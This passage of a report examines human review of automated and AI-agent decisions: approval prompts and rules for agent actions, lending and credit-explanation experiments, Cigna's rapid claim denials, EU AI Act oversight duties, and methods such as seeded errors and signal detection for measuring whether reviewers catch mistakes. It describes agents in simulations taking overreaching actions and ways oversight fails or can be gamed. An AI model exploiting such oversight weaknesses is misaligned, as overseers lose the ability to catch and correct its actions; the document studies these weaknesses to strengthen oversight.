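A real product would also need software to sort actions into categories. Yan built a program that did this using developers' descriptions of what their software can do. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. The experiment with people avoided such errors because Yan had assigned the categories by hand.

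### What the changes bought and cost

Reviewers take longer with better screens, and they spend most of the extra time on harmless requests. The table uses Hossain's results to estimate how much damage an unsafe action would have to do for each change to be worth the extra time. It assumes that one request in 1,000 is unsafe and that a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, and it treats the median times as averages.

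| Change | Fewer approvals per 100 unsafe requests | Extra refusals per 100 benign requests | Extra time per request | Damage needed to repay the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short prompt to exact details | 11.7 | 1.7 | 7.1 s | about $1,000 |
| Exact details to full log | 10.8 | 2.5 | 15.2 s | about $2,300 |
| Full log to combined consequence | 8.3 (uncertain) | 1.7 | −5.4 s | none |
| Short prompt to combined consequence | 30.8 | 5.8 | 16.9 s | about $900 |

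If each needless refusal takes five minutes to sort out, the last figure rises to about $1,900. Spending that much would be reasonable for sending confidential files to an auditor, but not for renaming a draft. The calculation also assumes that people would keep reading as carefully as they did over 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Developers who approve 97% of their prompts might get used to a longer screen and stop reading it. The combined screen took less time than the log and may have prevented more errors, but it requires a monitor whose records are complete and correct.

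In Yan's experiment, compared with approving every action, rules saved each person about seven prompts in the simulated day but let through about 1.4 more overreaching actions. Automated review saved eight prompts and let through about 0.4 more overreaching actions, an increase that could be due to chance. The result for automated review depends on a single set of model decisions about 18 actions. If the model had blocked the actions it flagged instead of prompting the user, it would have stopped all seven overreaching actions, but also three of the 11 that the user needed.

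A company could use both approaches by setting firm rules for actions that a task never requires and showing a combined consequence for the rest, so that people would have fewer requests to read. Neither experiment tested this.

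## Human review in lending and insurance

Bank and insurance employees were signing off on computer recommendations long before AI agents existed. The three cases below mostly concern decision algorithms, which grade applicants or flag claims, rather than agents that carry out tasks with tools. But the reviewer's job is much like answering an approval prompt, because the reviewer sees a recommendation with some of the information behind it and accepts or overrides it.

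### Bank staff and a discriminatory algorithm

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an algorithm from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources.

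The lending task used small sums of real money. A few months earlier, 528 members of the public had each borrowed 100 experimental units, worth €4.30, and invested them in a project that returned 300. They could send any amount back to the lender, and on average they sent 108. The bankers then saw 12 pairs of these borrowers and chose one from each pair to lend to. Each banker was paid whatever one of their chosen borrowers had sent back. The HR staff did a similar task in which they hired people to add up numbers.

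About a third of the professionals decided alone. The rest got recommendations from one of two AI systems that the researchers had trained on the borrowers' data. The "fair" AI used age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality. It strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The risk of discrimination was easy to see. The researchers told people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told people using the fair AI that relying on it would prevent this. The screen also broke each applicant's grade down by characteristic. For example, a man might get two plus signs for his gender and a woman two minus signs.

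The professionals followed both systems about equally, but not closely. When the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other (a plus against a minus, for example), they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, not far from the 50% expected by chance.

Most people with AI would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation. Instead, people with AI earned no more than people without it. Bankers received €4.40 on average, while the average borrower had sent back about €4.64. If the pairs of borrowers they saw were typical, bankers chose no better than they would have at random.

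Even this weak influence changed which applicants the professionals chose. Without AI, they favored women and Germans. With the fair AI, they still favored Germans but no longer favored women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

### Why a high override rate did not help

The Commission's website has two summaries of this experiment that are both accurate, although they seem to disagree. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) describes how often overseers followed the AI, and reports that they "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) compares the two AI systems, and reports that overseers were just as likely to follow the one programmed for fairness as the one that was not.

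The comparison matters more for oversight, because a reviewer who protects applicants has to reject discriminatory advice more often than fair advice. If the generic AI's advice counts as wrong and the fair AI's as sound, the catch rate and the false alarm rate are both about 45%, which gives a *d′* of zero. People often overrode the AI, but they did so about equally often whether its advice was fair or discriminatory.

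Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice. This is the opposite of automation bias, in which people simply obey the system, and which would have produced a low override rate. A bank that tracked only how often its staff override the AI might take a 45% override rate as a sign of vigorous oversight. Telling staff to override more wouldn't help if they did so indiscriminately, because they would also reject more of a fair system's advice.

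The *d′* of zero is a simplification. The two systems shared four inputs, so much of the generic AI's advice was probably unobjectionable, and a careful reviewer would have rejected only the recommendations that depended on gender or nationality. Equal overall rates could hide some selective overriding. If so, it wasn't enough to cancel the bias, because the generic AI still pushed people's choices toward men and Germans.

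Some people may have noticed the discrimination and followed the advice anyway. Their pay depended on how the applicants performed, and the generic AI predicted repayment more accurately than the fair one (92% against 85%), though the researchers did not test either system on a separate set of applicants. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 people, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They had no agreed rule for when evidence of discrimination should change a decision, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how decisions turned out.

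A €4.30 loan to a stranger is also very different from a mortgage, and a real loan officer must consider discrimination law and internal audits. The 55% is therefore not an estimate of how often bank staff follow AI at work. But the experiment shows that experienced professionals can override an AI often and still pass on its bias.

### Customers judging a credit decision

Customers may catch errors that bank staff miss, and they know things about their own finances that the staff may not. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial services regulator, published an experiment on which explanations help customers catch errors. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine themselves as five credit applicants in turn. An algorithm had helped the lender decide on each application, and participants had to accept or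 challenge the decision. They earned money for correct answers.

Two of the decisions, an acceptance and a rejection, were correct. The other three were wrong rejections, each with a different cause:

- **Wrong data.** The algorithm's data included a debt collection account that, according to the applicant's profile, did not exist.
- **Too much weight on one factor.** The algorithm rejected someone who earned £180,000 and was using 11% of their available credit, solely because of a debt collection account.
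- **A missing factor.** The algorithm ignored an applicant's income of £280,000.

People could confirm the first error by comparing two entries on the screen. The other two errors required judgment, because the algorithm had followed its own logic, which was poor.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it did not use, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. The second listed only the factors that the algorithm used, how important each was, and whether it made approval more or less likely. The third combined the information from the first two but covered only the factors used. The fourth added the exact decision rule, such as "if X is greater than Y, then accept".

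The table shows how often people judged each decision correctly. Some figures come from adding reported differences to the first column, so they may be off by a point.

| | All data | Factors used | Combined | Combined plus rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct rejection | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
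| Missing factor | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Confident they could challenge a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |

On average, people caught 73% of the three errors with the list of all data and 61% with the combined explanation plus the rule. They wrongly challenged about 5% of the correct decisions in both cases. The extra detail led them to catch fewer errors, yet they were more confident with it.

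### How a list of data can help and hurt

The list of all data was clearly better than the other three explanations at helping people spot faulty logic, but slightly worse than two of them at helping people spot wrong data. Belton and colleagues offer a separate hypothesis for each result.

For wrong data, they suggest that a false entry is harder to find in a longer list because someone checking it against the applicant's profile has more rows to compare, including rows for data the algorithm never used. This effect was small. The list of factors and the combined explanation each raised the catch rate by about two points, and the version with the rule made no significant difference.

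For faulty logic, they suggest that describing the algorithm's reasoning leads people to check whether the algorithm followed it. In both cases of faulty logic, the algorithm had followed its reasoning, so the explanation seemed to confirm the decision. People who saw only a list of data had no reasoning to check, so they had to judge for themselves whether someone with that income and those debts was a good risk. The third and fourth explanations differed only in the rule, and adding it cut the catch rate from 71% to 59% for one error and from 36% to 31% for the other, which supports this idea.

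An approval prompt could have the same effect. Suppose the accounts agent explains that it pays any invoice below €20,000 from an approved supplier. The finance employee can confirm that the €18,400 invoice meets both conditions without ever checking the contract.

The averages for past applicants may also have helped reveal the error, because an income of £280,000 stands out next to the average. The other explanations covered only the data that the algorithm used, so they may have left out this comparison.

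How the explanations rank depends on which errors are tested. Assuming the two kinds of faulty logic were equally common, the list of factors would catch more errors than the list of all data only if more than about 80% of errors came from wrong data. A lender with a sound model and inaccurate records could easily have that mix of errors. All three errors in the experiment were wrong rejections, so a person who challenged every rejection would have scored 80%, almost the same as the best group. The experiment did not test whether people would notice being wrongly approved for a loan they couldn't repay.

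Whether the logic was faulty was also partly a matter of opinion. Belton and colleagues called a decision wrong when it differed from their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment, but a cautious lender might still turn down a high earner with a recent debt collection account. Participants could prove only one of the three errors, the wrong data, and over 90% of them caught it with every explanation. People compared two short entries well when both were on the same screen and they had a reason to look.

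### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a March 2023 article by the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes a system at the US health insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The software checks claims against a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim doesn't match the list, the software sends it to one of the company's doctors for review as a proposed denial.

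Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Former employees said the doctors signed off on denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former doctor said signing off on 50 took ten seconds.

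Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that a doctor who was "truly rubber-stamping" software output would struggle to comply with the state's law.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that nobody is denied care, because the review takes place after treatment. In a later statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

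Customers sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) gives both sides' positions. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. The customers say the doctors' approval is superficial and that nobody evaluates each patient's claim.

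In March 2025, the judge dismissed the customers' main claim, for benefits under their insurance plans. He let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and broken California's unfair competition law. When the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August 2026, the case was in the later part of discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The California court had not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. The parties proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the customers can sue as a class, and the existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar case is pending in Connecticut.

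### What review time can prove

An average of 1.2 seconds doesn't mean that every claim got 1.2 seconds, but it does limit how many could have got more. If a share *s* of the claims took at least *t* seconds each, the average must be at least *s* × *t*. Therefore

*s* ≤ 1.2 / *t*.

The doctors could have spent a full minute on at most 2% of the claims (about 6,000 of the 300,000), and only by spending no time on the rest. If the figure is right, they cannot have read the patient's file in more than a small fraction of cases.

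Cigna allowed much more time for other decisions. An article reposted by PNHP, an organization of US doctors, reports that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorization, a request for approval before treatment. That is 200 times as long, but some of Cigna's doctors complained that it wasn't enough to do those cases well. Prior authorizations often concern expensive treatments, so they may need more thought than a mismatch between two codes.

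A short review does not prove that a denial was wrong. Cigna argues that its doctors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies that already reflected the medical evidence. If a policy settles a claim, comparing two codes is enough. Software can do that accurately, so the doctor's signature adds no protection. The doctor is useful only when the policy doesn't fit the patient, and the codes alone may not show that.

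A longer review doesn't prove that someone checked properly. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor apparently considered his records but upheld the denial because they showed no earlier deficiency. Van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer outside the company later overturned the decision.

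The recorded time also depends on what the clock measures. If it covers only the final click, it leaves out any reading the doctor did beforehand. If it covers a batch of 50 claims, the average is the same whether the doctor divided the time equally or spent most of it on one claim. Fully interpreting the 1.2 seconds would require knowing when the clock started and what was on the doctor's screen.

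Successful appeals are better evidence of wrong denials, but they cover few cases. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. A later ProPublica article describes a letter to Cigna in which US representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers said that about 80% of certain prior authorization denials are overturned. Those were not PxDx denials. But if 5% of the 300,000 patients appealed and 80% of them won, that would show that 12,000 denials, or 4%, were wrong and 3,000 were right. Nobody would know how many of the other 285,000 were wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. People who expect to win are probably more likely to appeal, which suggests that the error rate among the other denials would be below 80%.

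The low appeal rate also gives the insurer less reason to check. Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that reviewing and processing a denial in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims. PxDx made it cheap to deny them. If Cigna wrongly denies a $350 test and 5% of patients appeal successfully, its expected payout is $17.50 per wrongful denial, while the other 95% of patients bear the full $350. Careful review would mainly protect patients, who have no say in how long the doctor spends.

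### What the rules ask of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, one of the most explicit rules on human review, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, under access to essential services.

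Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amendment that took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay.

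Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not expressly require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. A regulator could read a duty to test into the word "effectively". The European Data Protection Supervisor's definition of effective oversight, which is based on outcomes, lends some support to that reading.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment shows why the difference matters, because its participants had much of what Article 14 calls for. They knew the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, could see how it graded each characteristic, and could override it with one click, but they still passed on its bias. A warning about automation bias would have been irrelevant to people who were already ignoring much of its advice. EU Policy Lab says it hopes the findings will inform the standards and guidelines that put the Act into practice. Those standards could require a test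 with known errors, which the Act does not.

Gaudeul and colleagues note that European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender that relies on an employee to approve each decision therefore has a reason to show that the employee does more than press a button, though evidence of this would not show how many errors the employee catches.

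Belton and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that the existing rules of the UK's FCA did not directly address the explainability of AI systems. The FCA's Consumer Duty, its general rules on how firms treat retail customers, does require firms to test their communications where appropriate and monitor whether they support good outcomes. This comes closer to requiring evidence than Article 14 does, but it concerns what customers understand rather than what a firm's own reviewers catch.

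Asking customers for their opinion would not be a sufficient test. The explanation that the largest number of people found sufficient also led to the worst judgments, and Belton and colleagues recommend measuring people's decisions as well as their opinions.

The California regulations at issue in the Cigna case call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. The customers argue that state law requires licensed physicians, not computers, to decide what is medically necessary. What counts as a computer making the decision may also matter, since Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm."

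None of these requirements, as described in the case, makes an insurer measure how many wrong denials its doctors stop. The court could therefore find Cigna's reviews too superficial even if most of the denials were correct, or find them sufficient without anyone learning how many mistakes the doctors would have caught.

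## How to measure whether people check

A company can measure how many errors its reviewers catch even if no court or regulator requires it. Suppose the accounts agent prepares 2,000 supplier payments a month, 20 of which are wrong, and the reviewers approve 97% of the payments.

That leaves 60 refusals. If they include 18 of the 20 wrong payments, the catch rate is 90%. If the reviewers refused 60 payments at random, they would catch an average of 0.6 errors, or 3%. The approval rate is 97% in both cases, even though the reviewers catch most of the overpayments in the first and almost none in the second.

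### Six measures, from strongest to weakest

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions on seeded errors | Whether reviewers stop known mistakes | The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Reading time | The most reading that could have taken place | The document may be open while the reviewer is on the phone |
| Clicks on source links | Whether reviewers opened the evidence | They may not have read the relevant part |
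| Hovers over source links | Whether the pointer reached a link | The pointer may have been on its way somewhere else |
| Approval rate | How many proposals reviewers accept | It barely changes with the catch rate when errors are rare |
| Stated trust | What reviewers say they believe | People can distrust an agent and still approve its work |

Hovers, clicks and reading time measure the early steps of a check, so they can show that a reviewer stopped early but not that the reviewer finished. In Kim's experiment, people who opened a source for a wrong answer usually still answered wrongly.

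Reading time is most informative when it is very short, as with Cigna's 1.2-second reviews. A long reading time proves much less, because a reviewer whose mind is wandering can keep a contract open for several minutes without taking it in. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people searching for rare or common targets, reports that people missed the rare ones mainly because their minds wandered.

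The approval rate ranks below these measures because it doesn't show whether anyone looked at the evidence. It is conclusive only when reviewers approve everything, which means they catch no errors. Stated trust ranks last, but asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision is still useful. Grunde-McLaughlin's redesigned display seems to have made people more confident when they accepted errors without changing the catch rate, and a company that measured only catches would have missed this.

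### Planting errors among real payments

If the company plants 60 errors, it can measure its catch rate without having to search for errors, because it already knows where they are. It could also measure the rate without planting any, by having auditors recheck payments after the reviewers have decided. But only 1% of payments are wrong, so the auditors would have to recheck about 6,000 to find 60 errors.

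Suppose it plants ten a month for six months, and the reviewers catch 12 of the 60. The catch rate is 20%, but with so few errors the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for a percentage based on a small count. If *p* is the observed catch rate and *n* the number of planted errors, the 95% interval is

[*p* + *k*²/(2*n*) ± *k*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *k*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *k*²/*n*), with *k* = 1.96.

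For 12 out of 60, this gives a range of about 12% to 32%, which rules out both 90% and 3%, the two figures that were consistent with the approval rate. If reviewers catch real errors at the same rate, they stop between two and six of the 20 each month.

The formula treats the 60 decisions as independent, although some reviewers are more careful than others. If six reviewers each saw ten planted errors, and the correlation between two decisions by the same person was 0.1, the interval would widen to about 10–37%.

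Reviewers will also catch some errors by luck. Those who refuse 2% of payments, whatever the payments contain, would "catch" 1.2 of the 60 errors on average. Asking for a reason with each refusal helps identify these cases, because a reviewer who refused an inflated invoice over its layout hasn't noticed the fee.

### Judgment and caution

A catch rate of 20% could mean that reviewers can't tell wrong payments from sound ones, or that they can tell them apart fairly well but refuse only when very sure. Signal detection theory separates the two explanations by using the false alarm rate as well as the catch rate.

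Suppose the reviewers refuse 2% of sound payments during the six-month test, slightly fewer than before. Their sensitivity (*d′*) is then *z*(20%) − *z*(2%) = −0.84 − (−2.05) ≈ 1.21.

Their criterion, which measures how reluctant they are to refuse, is

*c* = −[*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]/2 = −[−0.84 − 2.05]/2 ≈ 1.45.

A *d′* of 1.21 means the reviewers have some ability to spot errors. Given one wrong payment and one sound payment picked at random, they would find the wrong one more suspicious about 80% of the time.

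A *c* of zero would mean they were as likely to miss an error as to refuse a sound payment. Their *c* of 1.45 means they lean heavily towards approval. With the same *d′* and a *c* of zero, they would catch 73% of errors but also refuse 27% of sound payments, or about 540 a month.

A smaller change might be worthwhile. If the reviewers held 5% of sound payments instead of 2%, they would catch about 33% of errors. Each month they would stop between two and three more errors and hold about 59 more sound payments, or roughly 23 needless holds for each extra error stopped. If a hold costs €5 of staff time, the company would pay about €115 to stop one more wrong payment, which is a good price if the typical overpayment is €3,600.

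The remedy also depends on which number is the problem. If *d′* is low, staff need better evidence, such as a link to the exact clause or a display that puts the invoice amount next to the contract fee. If *c* is too high for the stakes, the company could stop criticizing staff for delays or make it easier to hold a payment.

Both formulas assume that reviewers' suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for sound payments and one for wrong ones. Tests of airport screeners have found that this doesn't always hold, so a company should report the two rates along with *d′* and *c*. The formulas also fail if reviewers catch none or all of the planted errors, because *z* is then infinite. A common fix replaces a rate of zero with 1/(2*n*) and a rate of 100% with 1 − 1/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of planted errors. For 60 errors, these are 0.8% and 99.2%.

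### Why people miss rare errors

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner drew attention to it in 2005 with *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. In an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

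Wolfe later helped test the effect in a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognizing an added case, and together they missed 30% of the added cancers.

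Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours. Half of the images in this session showed cancer, and the radiologists missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that their decisions would affect no patient. Evans and colleagues argue that people should be more motivated when they think a patient is real, which would make the laboratory result worse. But people may concentrate harder for three hours when they know researchers will score them.

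Other experiments have varied how common targets were and little else. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, with a change in criterion of about 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects.

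The shift was larger in studies that told people after each decision whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people probably learn to expect nothing. Payment reviewers seldom get such feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them. The meta-analysis also covered only visual search, which differs from comparing an invoice with a contract.

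### How a test can flatter reviewers

If the effect applies to payments, a test with many errors will overstate how well reviewers do in everyday work. Suppose the company skips the six-month test and gives its reviewers 100 invoices one afternoon, half of them wrong. They soon notice that errors are common and become more willing to refuse. If their *c* falls from 1.45 to zero while their *d′* stays at 1.21, they will catch 73% of the errors. The company might conclude that its reviewers stop about 15 of the 20 errors each month, when they stop about four.

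*c* may not fall all the way to zero. Based on the error rates that Evans and colleagues report, their radiologists' *c* was about 0.44 lower in the laboratory than in the clinic. A fall of that size would raise the payment reviewers' catch rate from 20% to 34%, which would still be misleading. The radiologists' *d′* was also higher in the laboratory, about 1.8 compared with 1.4, so they caught more cancers there not only because they were more willing to report one.

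In most of the experiments on links and prompts, the AI was wrong between a fifth and half of the time. People would probably catch a smaller share of the errors if an agent were wrong only 1% of the time. Comparisons between two designs in the same experiment are safer, since both groups saw the same number of errors, but a design that helps people who are watching for errors may do less for people who expect none.

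People can also miss a rare kind of error even when they often see other kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of targets from the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Payment reviewers who often see wrong amounts may therefore catch those but miss a fraudulent change of bank account that happens once a year. An average catch rate based mostly on wrong amounts would not reveal this.

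### Fictional threats at airports

Airports have long tested screeners by planting targets in their ordinary work. A system called Threat Image Projection adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real traveler's bag. If the screener reports it, a message says the threat was not real. Screeners also get a message if they miss one. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), many countries require the system, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

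Planting threats may also improve performance. Becker and colleagues tested this by having 102 students search for a T among L-shaped figures. A T was present in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with a known target and feedback, either spread out or in one block with 50% targets, students found more targets in the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

However, when students had to look for either a T or an O, the planted trials mostly helped them find whichever letter appeared more often in those trials. Similarly, if the company plants only inflated fees, its reviewers may learn to look for those, and its measured catch rate will rise while other errors still get through.

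The planted trials with spread-out targets also raised the overall share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. A company would have to plant hundreds of errors a month to match that. Planting ten a month would raise the share of wrong payments only from 1% to about 1.5%, so the reviewers probably wouldn't become much more alert. That makes ten a month less useful for training reviewers but better for measuring how they perform day to day.

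Evidence on the benefits is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes earlier experiments in which short periods of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare targets but also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image.

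### Designing a sound test

The planted errors should resemble the company's real ones. The company could start with mistakes that auditors or suppliers have found, such as inflated fees, duplicate invoices, changed bank accounts and charges for work that nobody did. Each planted payment also needs the kind of confident explanation and working links that the agent normally provides. An invoice from an invented supplier with an odd name would test only whether reviewers notice odd names. Even a good selection leaves out errors that nobody has discovered yet.

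A planted payment must not go through if a reviewer approves it. In Anthropic's test with a planted command, approval was harmless because only the text on the screen had changed. The accounts department needs a similar safeguard, which could be a block after the approval step, where the reviewer can't see it. If the department alters a real invoice for the test, it also has to pay the correct amount on time.

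The company also needs a plan for refusals, because a reviewer who spots a wrong fee may phone the contractor. Evans and colleagues waited until radiologists tried to file an abnormal report before telling them the case was planted. The company could likewise tell reviewers as soon as they refuse a planted payment. It should wait until the test ends to reveal the planted payments they missed, so that reviewers don't become more careful partway through.

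#### A comparison group

A catch rate of 20% doesn't show whether source links helped, because reviewers might catch 20% of errors without them. To find out, the company needs a second group that sees the same payments without links but can still look up contracts in the shared folder. To test the approval prompt, the company could have one group approve each payment and give another group a daily list of payments due to go out that evening, with the power to stop any of them. If both groups stop the same number of errors, the prompt adds work without preventing more errors than the list does.

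The company should assign people to these groups at random. If reviewers choose for themselves, the careful ones may choose links, which would make links look more effective than they are. Each reviewer should stay in one group, rather than see links on a random half of payments, because reviewers may carry their habits from one payment to the next. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows that randomizing single decisions can give biased results for this reason. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance it reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behavior over repeated use.

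#### Changes over time

Habits take time to form, so the test should last for weeks or months. In the three-week study of phone warnings, students became less careful over time when the warnings always looked the same, and a one-day test would have missed this decline.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that separates the effects of a new tool from the effects of getting used to it. Some people have the tool throughout, some never have it, some receive it at staggered times, and others lose it at staggered times. Suppose the company tests source links this way and gets these catch rates in the sixth month:

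| Reviewers' experience with links | Catch rate in month six |
| --- | --- |
| Never had them | 20% |
| Got them for the first time that month | 40% |
| Had them from the start | 25% |
| Had them for five months, then lost them | 15% |

Links immediately raise the catch rate from 20% to 40%. Habituation then lowers it to 25% among reviewers who have had links all along, leaving a gain of 5 percentage points after six months. In the last row, reviewers who lose their links do 5 points worse than those who never had any, which suggests a loss of skill. Comparing only the first and third rows would show the small remaining gain but miss the larger initial one.

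This design needs many people. With six monthly periods, it has 12 schedules, so it needs at least 12 reviewers, one for each. In one set of simulations by Wang and Baiocchi, it needed at least 175 people when habits were strong, and thousands when they were weak, to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomizing single decisions did. They also designed it for tools that give a single recommendation and don't change during the trial, whereas companies often update their agents.

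#### How many errors to plant

Even a simple comparison of two groups may be impractical for one accounts department. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 20% to 35%, the company would need about 140 planted errors in each group. At ten errors a month across both groups, that would take more than two years. Detecting a rise to 50% would take about 40 errors in each group, or eight months of testing. Both tests would need more errors to allow for differences between reviewers.

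The company could plant errors more often, but this would make them less rare. A vendor that sells the same agent to hundreds of companies is in a better position, because it could plant a few errors at each customer that agreed to take part and pool the results.

#### Fair treatment of staff

Reviewers should know in advance that the company will plant errors, even if they don't know when or where. All 14 radiologists in the hospital study gave written consent, and none reported recognizing a planted case. Telling reviewers may make them more careful at first, which is another reason to keep measuring for months.

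The company should also avoid judging individuals on a handful of cases. If one reviewer catches two of ten planted errors, the Wilson interval for their true catch rate runs from about 6% to 51%. For a reviewer who catches five, it runs from 24% to 76%. These ranges overlap so much that the first reviewer could easily be the better one. Results for the whole team are more reliable, and more useful if the main problem is that everyone has 15 seconds to review each payment.

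### Time-based warning signs

Planted errors come up only occasionally, but software records every review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest using these records to notice when people are paying less attention. They propose two warning signs: people spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays constant, or they don't spend more time when the agent's work becomes more complex.

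The first sign has many possible causes. Suppose the average review falls from 90 seconds to 40 while reviewers still approve 97% of payments. They may have stopped reading contracts, but they may also have learned where to find the fee, or the agent's links may now open at the right page. The constant approval rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If reviewers went from catching 90% of errors to 20%, and still refused 2% of sound payments, refusals would fall only from about 58 a month to 44. Normal variation between months could easily hide that difference.

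The second sign is better because it comes from comparing reviews by the same person in the same period. Suppose a reviewer takes eight seconds to approve an invoice whether it has one line or 40. Practice doesn't explain this well, since even an expert needs longer to compare 40 prices than one. But software may already have compared the prices, or the reviewer may reasonably have checked only the total. The sign is a good reason to look more closely at how people review long invoices, but it doesn't prove that they are careless.

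Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people disagree with the agent less often over time, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. A fall in disagreement has the same weakness as the approval rate, because a better agent deserves fewer refusals. Requests for information are more promising. If reviewers open the contract as rarely for a €200,000 payment as for a €200 one, they are probably not focusing on the payments that matter most. However, this measure counts only whether reviewers open the evidence, and Mitchell and colleagues propose it as a new idea they have not tested.

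All of these signs become less reliable if managers turn them into targets. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. If the company flags every review under 30 seconds, reviewers can leave each payment on the screen for 31 seconds without checking it. Making people wait doesn't solve the underlying problem either. Becker and colleagues note that a forced delay did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate staff.

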